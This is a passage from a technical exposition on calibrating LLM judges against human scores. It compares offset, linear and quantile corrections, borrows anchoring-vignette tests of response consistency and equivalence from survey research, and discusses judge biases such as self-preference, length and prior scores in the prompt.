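A judge that ignored the essays and always gave the average human score would have an error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores. The uncorrected judges did worse than this on average, and the best correction did only about 14% better. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the human scores, which no judge could predict.

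At a pass mark, the benefit is larger. Sunkavalli set a threshold of 600 points and looked at Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges:

| Correction | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Offset | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear map | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Equipercentile map | 14% | 14% | 28% |

The percentages are shares of all essays, and the human scores define the correct result. Calibration removed most of the wrongful failures, but wrongful passes rose from almost none to 16%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

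The English essays show how much of the problem comes from the judges rather than from unreliable human scores. On the first set, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6 and the second trained rater as the standard, the median uncalibrated judge wrongly failed 66% of the essays (range 11% to 86%), while the first trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

### Matching the distribution of scores

Züfle and colleagues judged corrections by a different standard. From 1,636 conversations that the participants had scored for success, they fitted each correction on 8, 32 or 128 and then measured the Wasserstein distance between the judge's corrected scores and the human scores for the others. For two lists of equal length, this means sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between scores in the same position. Here are the average distances, where lower is better:

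| Correction | 8 random | 32 random | 128 random | 32 optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Offset | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Least-squares line | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Matching mean and spread | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Line with the smallest Wasserstein distance | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Matching lowest and highest scores | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

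The least-squares line has a smaller expected error on individual items than any other straight line, but it was no better than leaving the scores alone when the items were random. It narrows the range too much to reproduce the human distribution. Matching the lowest and highest scores made things worse, probably because two unusual conversations can determine the whole correction.

For the optimized sets, Züfle and colleagues tried 1,000 random selections and kept the one that worked best for all judges except the one they were about to test. This helped most with small sets. With 8 conversations, it reduced the distance that remained after matching mean and spread from 0.64 to 0.49, but with 128 it made no real difference. They recommend using their optimized set of 32 conversations to match mean and spread, which takes only a simple formula. The correction also brought the judges' score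 distributions closer together on conversations with AI systems.

Two sets of scores can have the same distribution and still differ on every item. If humans score three conversations 2, 5 and 9, and the judge scores the same three 5, 9 and 2, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets is zero even though every judge score is wrong.

The judges' rank correlations with the human scores were 0.32 at best. If the ordinary correlation is about the same, matching mean and spread leaves an error on individual conversations of about 1.17 standard deviations of the human scores, compared with 1 for giving every conversation the average human score. By the formula above, matching mean and spread beats using the average only when the correlation is above 0.5. The distribution of corrected scores may look right on a chart, but the scores are a poor guide to whether a particular conversation went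 well.

Training can also bring the spread of a judge's scores closer to that of human raters without making the judge agree with them much more. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, fine-tuned three models on human ratings of medical advice in Indian languages. The spread of the models' scores rose from 32% to 107% of the human spread, but their average correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

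### When a flexible map is worth the extra items

The largest comparison of corrections so far gives a more favorable picture of quantile matching. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested 17 methods with four judges on five datasets, all with five-point scales. They held back 30% of the data for testing. These are medians across the datasets, judges and criteria, and the figures for uncorrected grades follow from the improvements they report:

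| Correction | Average absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Least-squares line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic map | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

Quantile matching, the proposed method, ranked first overall. It was clearly better at matching the distribution, which it is designed to do, but only slightly better than the fitted line on individual items. None of the methods changed the typical rank correlation with human scores, which stayed at 0.494.

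The method probably did better here than on the ENEM essays for two reasons. First, a five-point scale has only four steps between grades to estimate, while ENEM totals can take 26 values. Second, Subasic and colleagues averaged the absolute errors, whereas Sunkavalli squared them before averaging, which gives occasional large errors more weight.

More calibration data brought little improvement. For methods fitted in one go, using all the data reduced the error by only 4.3% compared with using a tenth of it. For methods that update after each item or batch, stopping at 100 items gave a typical error about 9% above the lowest that the same run reached, and at 200 items the gap was 5–6%. The dataset mattered more. No method calibrated well on BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own rubric and a single map is therefore a poor fit.

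Flexible maps can help most when the relationship between the judge's scores and the reference scores is curved. Morandi simulated a judge with a curved bias and used GPT-4's scores as the reference. On a scale of 1 to 5, a straight line reduced the average absolute error from 0.74 to 0.36 with 100 calibration items and did no better with 1,500. A neural network reached 0.34 with 100 items and 0.32 with 1,500. Because Morandi built the curve into the judge, this result shows that a network can learn such a curve, but not that real judges have one.

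The simulated judge also had a correlation of about 0.9 with the reference, so most of its error was correctable. A better map can remove much less of the error for a judge whose correlation is near 0.5. In most cases, it makes sense to start with an offset or a line, plot the remaining errors against the judge's grades, and try a curve only if the plot shows one.

### What remains after severity is removed

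The benefit of an offset varies greatly between judges. If a judge has a root-mean-square error of $E$ and an average gap of $a$ from the human scores, removing the gap completely leaves an error of $\sqrt{E^2 - a^2}$. Applying this to four of Sunkavalli's judges gives:

| Judge | Average gap | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 183 | about 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 165 | about 163 |
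| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 216 | about 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 243 | about 153 |

Llama 3.3 70B is more accurate than Sonnet 4.6 before the correction and less accurate after it, so judges that will be calibrated are better compared by their errors after calibration. Calibration can also bring a cheaper judge's error closer to that of a more expensive one. Subasic and colleagues found that it closed 84% of the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, although the gap widened for one very small model.

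After their average gaps were removed, Sunkavalli's twelve judges had errors of 15% to 18% of the ENEM scale. Trained raters of the English essays differed from each other by about 13% of their scales. The comparison is rough because the languages, rubrics and human graders differ, though it suggests that severity accounts for much, but not all, of the judges' disadvantage.

The remaining error may arise because a judge measures a different quality than humans do. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tries to distinguish a calibration mismatch, where a judge measures the same quality as humans on a different scale, from a validity gap, where it measures something else. It uses a graded response model, which has the same form as *AGORA*'s equation for a judge's thresholds. Unlike the many-facet Rasch model above, this model estimates a slope and a separate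 set of thresholds for each version of a judge's prompt. The researchers estimated the items' quality from each judge's grades and compared the median estimates at each level of the human score.

For the coherence of news summaries, the estimates from all seven judges rose steadily with the human scores, which points to a calibration mismatch. For the visual quality of edited images, some estimates leveled off or fell as the human scores rose, which suggests a validity gap that no increasing map can correct. A simpler check is to average the judge's raw grades at each human score and see whether the averages keep rising.

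Rescaling can leave most of the error in place even when a judge passes the check. On the text tasks, the judges' correlations with human scores were only about 0.2 to 0.5. At 0.5, a least-squares line leaves an error 13% smaller than giving every item the average human score, and at 0.2 the error is 2% smaller. Any larger gain requires changing the judge itself, for instance by rewriting the rubric or putting scored examples in the prompt.

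## Does a judge grade calibration items by the standard it applies to other work?

A correction fitted on calibration items works on live items only if the judge applies the same standard to both, an assumption called response consistency. Grades alone can't confirm this. Survey researchers have the same problem with self-ratings, and several have tested the assumption by collecting extra information that doesn't depend on how people use the answer scale.

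### Comparing self-ratings with an outside measure

Drinking is a convenient test case because drinks can be counted. About 3,500 students at University College Dublin completed a web survey run by Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues (2007) and reported in *Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales*. The students reported how many drinks they have on a typical day when they drink. They also rated their own drinking as mild, moderate, some cause for concern, excessive or extreme, and used the same scale to rate the drinking of a hypothetical John or Mary who has a stated number of drinks on a night out.

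If response consistency holds, students who usually have eight drinks should describe their own drinking much as they describe John's when he has eight. This table shows the share who answered "excessive" or "extreme":

| Amount | All students, about John or Mary | Students who drink this much, about John or Mary | The same students, about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 to 10 drinks | 38.7% | 19.2% | 19.6% |
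| 10 or more drinks | 70.3% | 39.9% | 47.8% |

Heavy drinkers were far more tolerant than students in general, and about as tolerant of John and Mary as of themselves. In the second row, students were somewhat harsher on themselves than on John and Mary, perhaps because the self-rating covers a year of drinking while the vignette covers one night.

The formal test was less clear. Van Soest and colleagues could only test response consistency by assuming that the number of drinks and the self-rating reflect the same underlying behavior. Models that dropped one of these two assumptions fit significantly better than a model that kept both. The researchers considered the second assumption the more likely problem, because the number of drinks on a typical day doesn't measure how often someone drinks. The best model by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters,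 kept response consistency. Correcting for scale use raised the correlation between the objective and subjective measures from 0.64 to 0.73. The published version, *Validating the Use of Anchoring Vignettes for the Correction of Response Scale* (2011), comes to the same conclusion.

Health is harder to count. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) used a survey of older people in England that included nine tests of mental abilities, such as recalling ten words or naming as many animals as possible in a minute. It measured mobility with a timed eight-foot walk and questions about specific tasks, such as climbing stairs or picking up a coin.

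Suppose two groups of people have the same test results but rate their own memory differently. If the tests capture everything relevant, the groups must have different thresholds for their ratings. Comparing the test results with the self-ratings therefore gives an estimate of the thresholds people use for themselves, without vignettes. The vignette ratings give a second estimate, and the two should match if people rate the vignettes by the same thresholds they use for themselves (response consistency). They didn't match for either cognition (p = 0.003) or mobility (p < 0.001).

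The researchers had expected one of the mismatches. People under 65 without a job reported more trouble with memory and concentration than their test results would predict, but they were no stricter about the people in the vignettes. Poor health can justify not working, so they may have had a reason to overreport their own problems but not a fictional person's. In another mismatch, white respondents seemed lenient about their own mobility and strict about the vignettes, but this finding is less reliable because almost 99% of the sample was white, which left about 15 other respondents for comparison.

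The tests may also have missed something. If people with jobs have better concentration in some way that the nine tests don't capture, the method will mistake this for a difference in thresholds. Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore added a weaker test that compares only the distances between thresholds. A missed ability moves all of a group's estimated thresholds by the same amount $c$, which cancels:

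$$(\tau^2 + c) - (\tau^1 + c) = \tau^2 - \tau^1$$

This test still rejected response consistency for mobility (p = 0.026) but not for cognition (p = 0.287). Passing it proves little, though, because the distances between thresholds stay the same if people raise all their thresholds equally when they rate themselves. A judge that adds one point to every live item would pass for the same reason.

In this survey, the correction slightly weakened the correlation between self-ratings and the objective measures, from 0.51 to 0.46 for cognition and from 0.42 to 0.40 for mobility. Bago d'Uva and colleagues suggest that vignettes may work better for narrower concepts, such as drinking.

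The choice of a single calibration vignette can also determine whether a correction succeeds or fails. Voňková (2011), in *The Use of Subjective Survey Data*, corrected self-ratings of memory and concentration with one vignette at a time and compared them with a numeracy test. Before correction, the correlation between the predicted levels on the two measures was 0.75. One vignette lowered it to 0.54 and another raised it to 0.78, with the same self-ratings and test each time.

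### Vignettes that describe the respondent

A more direct test is to have people rate a description of themselves without telling them whose it is. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues did this with an American internet panel in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* (2011), and Voňková's thesis gives the details. In December 2008, respondents rated their own health in several areas and answered specific questions about each. For sleep, the questions covered falling asleep, waking during the night and feeling rested in the morning. In March 2009, each respondent rated three vignettes per area in random order. One was a replica built from that respondent's earlier answers, and the other two described different situations to make the replica harder to spot.

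Under response consistency, ratings of the replicas should have the same distribution as the original self-ratings. They did for sleep, but not for mobility, concentration, breathing or mood. People may have held themselves to a different standard, but the mismatch could also arise if a few survey answers don't describe someone's health fully or if people's standards changed over the three months. Kapteyn and colleagues found signs that problems like these, rather than a failure of response consistency, may have been the main cause.

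Other evidence is mixed but somewhat more favorable. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015) tested widely used health vignettes on more than 52,000 people in ten countries and found encouraging results for response consistency, but vignette equivalence often failed. *Anchoring vignettes for health comparisons* reports interviews about how people had reached their ratings and concludes that some may not have rated themselves and the vignettes in the same way.

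### Should the vignettes come first?

The order of the questions can also affect response consistency. *Anchoring Vignettes* gives two reasons for the original advice to put self-ratings before the vignettes. The order of the vignettes would change how they influenced later self-ratings, and most people can't keep a whole set of vignettes in mind while they rate themselves.

*Improving Anchoring Vignettes* tested the opposite order in randomized experiments by telephone and online. Rating the vignettes first led respondents to define the scale more similarly when they then rated themselves. A shortcut that combined the vignette and the self-rating into one direct comparison produced less consistent and less informative answers.

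Asking for self-ratings first measures the scale that people already use, while asking for them last encourages people to use the same scale. Similarly, developers of LLM judges can leave the prompt alone and correct the grades afterwards, or put scored examples in the prompt to make the judges grade more alike.

Adding scored examples to a judge's prompt creates a new judge, which has to grade the calibration items again. The examples cannot also serve as calibration items, because the prompt would already contain their scores.

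### When bias becomes a calibration error

LLM judges avoid some of the problems that survey respondents have. A judge that receives the same text in the same prompt cannot tell whether the item is there for calibration. It would therefore pass a replica test with identical prompts, apart from noise. Response consistency can fail only if the calibration items and the other work differ in something the judge can react to.

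Suppose that a judge reacts to some feature of the work besides its quality, such as its length or which model wrote it. We can add this to the straight-line model:

$$g_{ij} = a_j + b_j q_i + d_j x_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount of the feature in item $i$, and $d_j$ is the number of points that judge $j$ adds for each unit of it. An offset fitted on calibration items includes the judge's average reaction to the feature in those items. If the judge has a slope of 1, the average error left in its corrected live grades is

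$$d_j(\bar x_{\text{live}} - \bar x_{\text{cal}})$$

where $\bar x_{\text{live}}$ and $\bar x_{\text{cal}}$ are the averages of the feature in the two sets. A bias therefore causes no average error if the feature is equally common in both sets. Research on judges' biases usually measures something like $d_j$. The size of the calibration error also depends on which items someone chose.

### Answers from the judge's own family

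Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor work from its own model or model family. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the biases that earlier studies have documented in LLM judges. One plausible cause is that the judge and the writer share blind spots. If a model gives a wrong date because its training data had the date wrong, a judge trained on the same data will probably miss the mistake.

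Suppose a judge adds half a point to answers from models in its own family, but the calibration items are all student essays or answers from other companies' models. A correction fitted to those items won't remove the bonus, so live answers from the judge's family will still score half a point too high.

Including the judge's family in the calibration set only partly solves this. If half the calibration items come from that family, the offset absorbs half of the half-point bonus, so live answers from the family score 0.25 too high and all others score 0.25 too low. The average over an even mix is right, but the gap between the two groups is still off by half a point. Correcting it takes either a separate offset for each group or a correction that accounts for the author, and both require calibration items from every group.

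This matters for published results because companies often use their own models as judges. When Anthropic has one Claude model grade several others, an equal bonus for all of them doesn't change the differences between their scores, but it would bias a comparison with another company's model.

A judge may give its own model family high grades because the answers are better, so showing self-preference requires comparing its grades with human scores, or with grades from unrelated judges, for the same answers.

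Preference leakage is a less visible version of the problem. Developers often train new models on text written by a stronger model. If that stronger model, or a close relative, later serves as the judge, it may favor the new model because the new model has picked up the stronger model's habits. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite *Preference Leakage*, a 2025 paper by Li, Sun and colleagues, as evidence that this happens. A calibration set written before the new model existed can't reveal this bias. The model's name doesn't help either, because a judge from one company can be related in this way to a model from another, and developers don't always disclose where their training data came from.

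There is evidence that judges have both biases, but how much error these add to a correction based on calibration items will vary with the judge and the items. It would be useful to measure this error for Züfle and colleagues' correction, which they fitted on conversations between people and also applied to conversations with AI systems. The judges' scores moved closer together on the AI conversations, but this would also happen if all the judges favored AI-written text by the same amount.

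### Length, polish and format

*Anchoring Vignettes* distinguishes the part of a vignette that describes the level being measured from its packaging, meaning everything else in the text. The packaging can affect the rating of the vignette, as long as the respondent's own circumstances affect the self-rating in the same way. Even a name can affect the rating. The Dublin students considered the same number of drinks more excessive for Mary than for John.

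Because judges prefer longer answers, they can easily apply a different standard to calibration items that are shorter than the live ones. For example, a judge might add 0.1 points per hundred words regardless of quality. If the calibration answers average 200 words and the live answers average 700, the corrected live grades will be half a point too high on average. Adding length to the correction, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* does, can remove this error, but only if the calibration items vary enough in length to show how length affects the judge's grades.

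Kapetanovic and colleagues also cite research that found both LLM and human judges are biased toward authority and attractive presentation. When the two share a bias, comparing their scores can't fully expose it. Both will give a polished but weak answer a high score, and the LLM judge will look well calibrated.

### Recognizing calibration items

If a public calibration set and its human scores end up in a judge's training data, the judge could reproduce memorized scores instead of assessing the work. A judge that grades other work too severely would then still look accurate on the calibration items, and a correction based on those items would be too small. A judge that had memorized only some of the items would be harder to interpret, because its severity would seem to vary at random.

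This mechanism is plausible but not established. Sunkavalli's judges may well have encountered the English competition essays in training, but they graded those essays severely, which shows that they weren't simply repeating the official scores. Prior exposure could still have had a smaller effect.

Keeping the items private would prevent this, but it conflicts with letting every laboratory use the same set. One compromise is to publish most of the items and keep a similar set private. If a judge scores the private items 0.8 points below the human scores but the public ones only 0.2 points below, it has probably seen the public ones before.

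### Earlier scores in the prompt

The best direct evidence that a judge's standard can change with context comes from an experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues. In many automated systems, a model revises its work until a judge accepts it, and the previous round's score stays in the prompt. The experiment tested whether that score affects the next one.

Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with five texts each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Each text was graded under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second also described the answer as a revision, and the third added an attempt number and a prior score to that description. The prior score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text. There were 100 calls for each combination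 of model, text, condition and temperature. Of the 192,000 calls in total, 185,271 produced a valid grade.

The table compares the third condition with the first:

| Judge | Change in average grade | Change in share of grades at 4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 points |
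| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | about 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4 points |

For every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, the average grade dropped by more than the choice of texts would easily explain. The changes in the last column for the two bottom rows could be due to chance. The effect was weakest for code review, averaging −0.05, compared with about −0.3 for the other three kinds of text.

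Psychologists call this kind of effect anchoring, a term unrelated to anchoring vignettes. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people who had just seen a wheel stop at 10 guessed that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations, while those who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

It isn't clear that the LLM judges responded to the prior score in the same way. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 went from a 93% probability of giving a 5 to a near certainty of giving a 4, and whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 hardly mattered. On one summary, higher prior scores led to higher grades. The third condition also added an attempt number, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the score. This matters little for calibration, because a real system would probably include all of these details together.

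Suppose a company calibrates GPT-4.1 with clean prompts and then uses it to grade revisions, with low earlier scores included in the prompts. On tasks like these, its live grades would be about 0.4 points lower for work of the same quality, and the calibration would not correct this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also become about 0.7 points more severe relative to Llama 3.3 70B for the same work.

A judge can also look better calibrated than it is. Developers often store calibration items together with their human scores, and if a script accidentally copies those scores into the prompt, the judge's grades may move toward them. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that labels in the prompt can influence a judge, though they didn't test accurate scores. When GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 marketing messages that another model had labeled wrongly, it corrected 22% of the labels when it couldn't see them and 11%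 when it could.

Telling the judge to ignore this information doesn't reliably help. On the one summary where the researchers tried it, GPT-4.1's grade fell by 0.46 points with a warning and 0.43 without. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. A warning helped with 219 messages that had originally been labeled correctly. A wrong label in the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68% without the warning, but accuracy was 74% with the warning, whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label. Leaving the information out is simpler than testing a warning for every judge and task.

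Other details in the prompt can affect a judge's grades. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement fell from 95% to 15% when models saw identical text attributed to different sources. Guerra and colleagues' judges also graded very differently when they could see the correct answer. Model names, file names and reference answers should therefore each be shown for both calibration items and other work, or for neither.

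### How to check the assumption

Some precautions take almost no effort. Each item should go to the judge in a separate call, with the same prompt and settings and no earlier grades. The calibration items should also pass through the same system as the live ones, mixed among them and with no label the judge can see. Then any change in the prompt, model version or text cleaning will affect both kinds of item equally.

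To test the system itself, we can borrow the idea of the replica vignette and send 100 live items that the judge has already graded in normal use through the calibration procedure. The text is identical, so the average grade should be too. Sunkavalli measured noise with a standard deviation of 43 points on the ENEM essays. With that much noise, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of only about 6 points out of 1000. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, something in the prompt or settings is affecting the grades.

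That test can't detect problems with the choice of calibration items. The best protection is to draw the items at random from the live work, with enough from each model to compare how the judge treats the models. Random selection matches the calibration items to the live work on length, format and authorship, and on features nobody has thought of. Another reason to prefer it is Zhang and Yang's finding that specially chosen items can overstate a change between judge versions. But live work changes over time while calibration items have to stay fixed, so a set can become unrepresentative. Adding some new items each year while keeping some old ones keeps scores linked between years.

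If two judges can both grade a sample of live items, we can test the correction from judge B's scale to judge A's by fitting it once on the calibration items and once on the live sample. If response consistency and vignette equivalence hold, the two corrections should differ only by random error. Sunkavalli's figures for noise and for each judge's idiosyncratic reactions to particular essays imply that the difference between the two offsets would have a standard error of about 27 points with 30 essays in each set and 15 points with 100. Even with 100 essays per set, we could reliably detect only a difference of several dozen points.

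When the corrections disagree, we can look for the cause in the errors on individual live items. We use the calibration items to learn how to predict judge A's grade from judge B's, subtract the prediction from judge A's actual grade on each live item, and compare these errors by author and length. If the errors are large only for answers from judge B's family, self-preference is a likely cause. If they grow with length, the judges probably differ in how much they reward long answers. If they are about the same for every kind of item, the prompts are worth checking first.

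Detecting a bias that both judges share, such as a bonus for long answers, requires human scores, as detecting shared severity does. These scores should cover some of the live items and ideally come from people with clear instructions about how much length and presentation should count. Based on the ENEM figures, the difference between the two offsets would have a standard error of about 22 points with 100 calibration essays and 100 live ones, so this check is also better at detecting large failures than small ones.

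## Do different judges see the same quality in a calibration item?

Vignette equivalence is the assumption that all judges see the same quality in a calibration item. If one judge sees more quality in the item than the others do, this can make a comparison wrong even when that judge applies one standard to everything. In surveys, vignette equivalence has often held up worse than response consistency.

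*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested the World Health Organization's vignettes in ten countries, including Ghana, India, Russia and the Netherlands, and a similar set on 4,528 Americans. The WHO surveys covered eight areas of health, such as pain, sleep and memory, with five vignettes for each. About a quarter of the 52,388 respondents rated each area's vignettes.

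### Order and distance

The simpler of the study's two tests measures the share of people who put the vignettes in the intended order, with ties counted as correct. In the ten countries, the share ranged from 44% for sleep to 70% for mobility. It was below 60% in half of the 80 combinations of country and health area. The Americans did better, at 71% to 91%, but they had only three vignettes to order.

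Ordinary noise can cause reversals, so a wrong order doesn't disprove equivalence. Nor does the right order prove it, because two groups can agree that one person is in more pain than another and disagree about how much more. Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. If everyone perceives the same level in each vignette, the distance between any two vignettes must be the same for every group. The test compares two models:

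$$V_{ij} = \alpha_j + \varepsilon_{ij} \qquad\qquad V_{ij} = \alpha_j + \lambda_j X_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the level that respondent $i$ perceives in vignette $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the vignette's own level, and $X_i$ holds the respondent's country, age, sex and education. Both models let respondents' thresholds vary with the same characteristics, so differences in scale use shouldn't count as differences in perception. Both also fix one vignette at zero, because the ratings only show the vignettes' relative levels. If equivalence holds, every $\lambda_j$ is zero and the second model fits no better than the first.

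The second model fit significantly better for all eight WHO sets and all five American ones. With samples this large, even a trivial violation can be significant, so the size of the differences matters more. For men under 50 with a primary education, the estimated distance between the mildest and worst pain vignettes was 1.3 units in Mexico, 2.2 in India, 3.5 in Ghana and 4.5 in Russia. One unit is the standard deviation of the noise in how people perceive a vignette. The average positions were still in the intended order within most countries, so checking only that order would have missed the problem.

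Mexico's figure may have another explanation, which is that some respondents may have taken the bottom category, "Extreme/Cannot do", to mean that they couldn't answer the question. Only 14% of Mexican respondents put the worst pain vignette in that category, compared with 49% elsewhere. In other countries, the content of the vignettes is a more likely cause. One pain vignette describes someone who hurts from computer work, and four vision vignettes mention reading, which means something different where many people can't read.

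The results for response consistency were better. In six of the countries, the researchers estimated people's thresholds once from the vignettes and once from self-ratings combined with eye or walking tests. The spacing of the thresholds was similar overall, although it differed clearly for vision in Russia. This comparison can't detect a constant shift between the two sets of thresholds.

Correcting the self-ratings didn't make them agree with the eye tests. Among people over 50 in those six countries, self-rated distance vision was best in China, followed by Mexico, and worst in India. The vignette correction left the whole ranking unchanged. Ghana ranked first on the eye tests and Mexico ranked last.

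Equivalence sometimes holds when groups have more in common. Ghana and South Africa passed the strict test for mobility, and France and the Netherlands passed it for sleep and self-care. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* found that equivalence held within India and most of the African countries it covered, but not within Tanzania or most of the Asian ones. The vignette correction can also help across languages. Menold, Biddle and colleagues surveyed refugees in Germany about their health care in *Reducing Cross-Cultural Comparability Bias Obtained with Measurement Invariance Analysis* (2023). Statistical tests rejected the comparability of the English and Arabic answers before the correction but not after. With only 183 English and 121 Arabic questionnaires, the tests could have missed moderate differences.

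Wording also affects equivalence. In an experiment with 2,550 people in Wisconsin, *In pursuit of anchoring vignettes that work* compared general health vignettes that mentioned no diseases with versions that mentioned heart disease or diabetes. All three sets violated equivalence, but the violations were larger when the text named a disease.

### Testing both assumptions at once

Peracchi and Rossetti (2013), in *The heterogeneous thresholds ordered response model*, devised a way to test both assumptions without an outside measure of health. They fit one model to the self-ratings and one to the ratings of each vignette. Each model shows how the answers vary with people's characteristics but can't separate perceived levels from thresholds. If both assumptions hold, a single set of thresholds must account for all the models. This gives more conditions than unknowns, so the data can contradict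 the assumptions. With three answer categories, one characteristic and $J$ vignettes, there are $2J - 1$ conditions to test.

They applied the test to three pain vignettes rated by 3,458 people aged 50 to 80 in eight European countries. A low p-value means that the data conflict with the assumptions:

| Vignettes used | p-value |
|---|---|
| All three | below 0.001 |
| Only the mild one | 0.19 |
| Only the moderate one | 0.20 |
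| Only the serious one | 0.05 |
| Mild and moderate | 0.001 |
| Mild and serious | below 0.001 |
| Moderate and serious | 0.31 |

Passing the test with a single vignette is almost no evidence of equivalence. In simulations with one characteristic and 1,000 respondents, the test flagged a large violation of equivalence 90% of the time with two vignettes but only 7% of the time with one, barely more than the 5% expected by chance.

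The mild vignette, about a monthly headache that a pill relieves, seems to be the problem because the other two pass the test without it. But people may perceive the mild one correctly and misperceive the other two by the same amount. Peracchi and Rossetti show that their test does not detect violations that are exactly the same for every vignette and threshold, even though these can bias the corrected comparison. They consider such violations unlikely.

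The results were also more favorable within subgroups. When the researchers divided the sample by sex and by whether people lived in a Mediterranean country, none of the four groups failed the test at the 5% level. Of the two assumptions, only equivalence concerns differences between people, so they suspect that it was the bigger problem. Violations are also harder to detect in smaller groups, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some halves of the sample failed while others of similar size passed.

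### How judges come to see different quality

Two LLM judges that read the same text in the same language avoid some of these problems, but they can still perceive its quality differently. The simplest reason is that one notices an error the other misses. If a history essay gives the wrong year for a treaty, a judge that knows the correct year may find the essay mediocre, while one that doesn't may find it good.

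Judges can also notice the same things and weight them differently. In this invented example, both judges agree completely about the accuracy and style of three answers. Judge A's grade is 70% accuracy and 30% style, and judge B's is the reverse:

| | Accuracy | Style | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain but correct answer | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Polished answer with errors | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
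| Even answer | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Suppose the plain answer is the only calibration item. Judge B seems 1.6 points more severe than judge A, so we add 1.6 to judge B's grades. The polished answer then gets 9.4 from judge B and 6.2 from judge A, so the correction has doubled their disagreement.

If the even answer is the only calibration item, the judges give it the same score, so the correction is zero. They still disagree by 1.6 points on each of the other two answers. A set of items that are equally good on every criterion can therefore satisfy vignette equivalence while hiding that the judges value different things. Adding completeness as a third criterion would give the judges more ways to differ.

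### Answers known to be right or wrong

Judges can fail to recognize a correct answer. In the audit by Guerra and colleagues, four small judges gave a 4 or 5 to only 73.3% of the correct answers when they graded without seeing the benchmark's answer, and to 97.5% when they were shown it. Showing it also widened the average gap between their grades for correct and wrong answers from 1.59 to 3.30 points.

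The graded answers and the rubric's five-point scale were the same in both conditions, so the judges probably often couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones without a reference answer. But the larger gap exaggerates how much they could learn from a reference, because the known-correct answer was the benchmark's own, and a judge that could see the reference only had to notice that the two matched.

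These figures pool the four judges, so they don't show whether the judges missed the same answers. Other results suggest that they often missed different ones. When the judges graded AI agents' answers without a reference, their agreement was only 0.235 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance level. Differences in severity may account for some of the disagreement. Guerra and colleagues still got stable estimates from their statistical model, but they warn that stable estimates don't show that a scale measures quality.

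### How an interaction term differs from severity

Severity is one number per judge, applied to everything the judge grades. An interaction term is an extra adjustment for one judge on one kind of material. If a judge grades essays, code and poems all one point lower than another judge, the difference is severity. If it grades essays and code one point lower but poems two points higher, a single constant can't correct the difference, and the poems need an interaction term.

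Sachdeva and Boudol estimated such terms for the nine language models in their hate-speech survey, which asks ten questions about each comment. They added one term to the many-facet Rasch model:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{answer } k)}{P(\text{answer } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \mu_{ij}$$

Higher answers mean more hatefulness. Comment $n$ has hatefulness $\theta_n$, question $i$ has difficulty $\delta_i$, language model $j$ has severity $\alpha_j$, and $\tau_k$ is the step to answer $k$. A more severe rater here is less likely to call a comment hateful. The researchers took $\theta$ and $\delta$ from human ratings and kept them fixed. The interaction $\mu_{ij}$ shows how much further language model $j$ departs from the human scale on question $i$. All nine models were less severe than the median human.

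If severity were the only difference, every $\mu_{ij}$ would be close to zero. Of the 90 terms, 30 differed significantly from zero, while chance alone would produce about 5 to 9, depending on the significance level. On the general question about hate speech, all nine models called comments hateful even more readily than their severity predicted. On dehumanization, violence and genocide, they generally applied those labels less readily than predicted. Examples of the largest disagreements suggest that the models took the severe questions more literally than people did and applied the general label more broadly.

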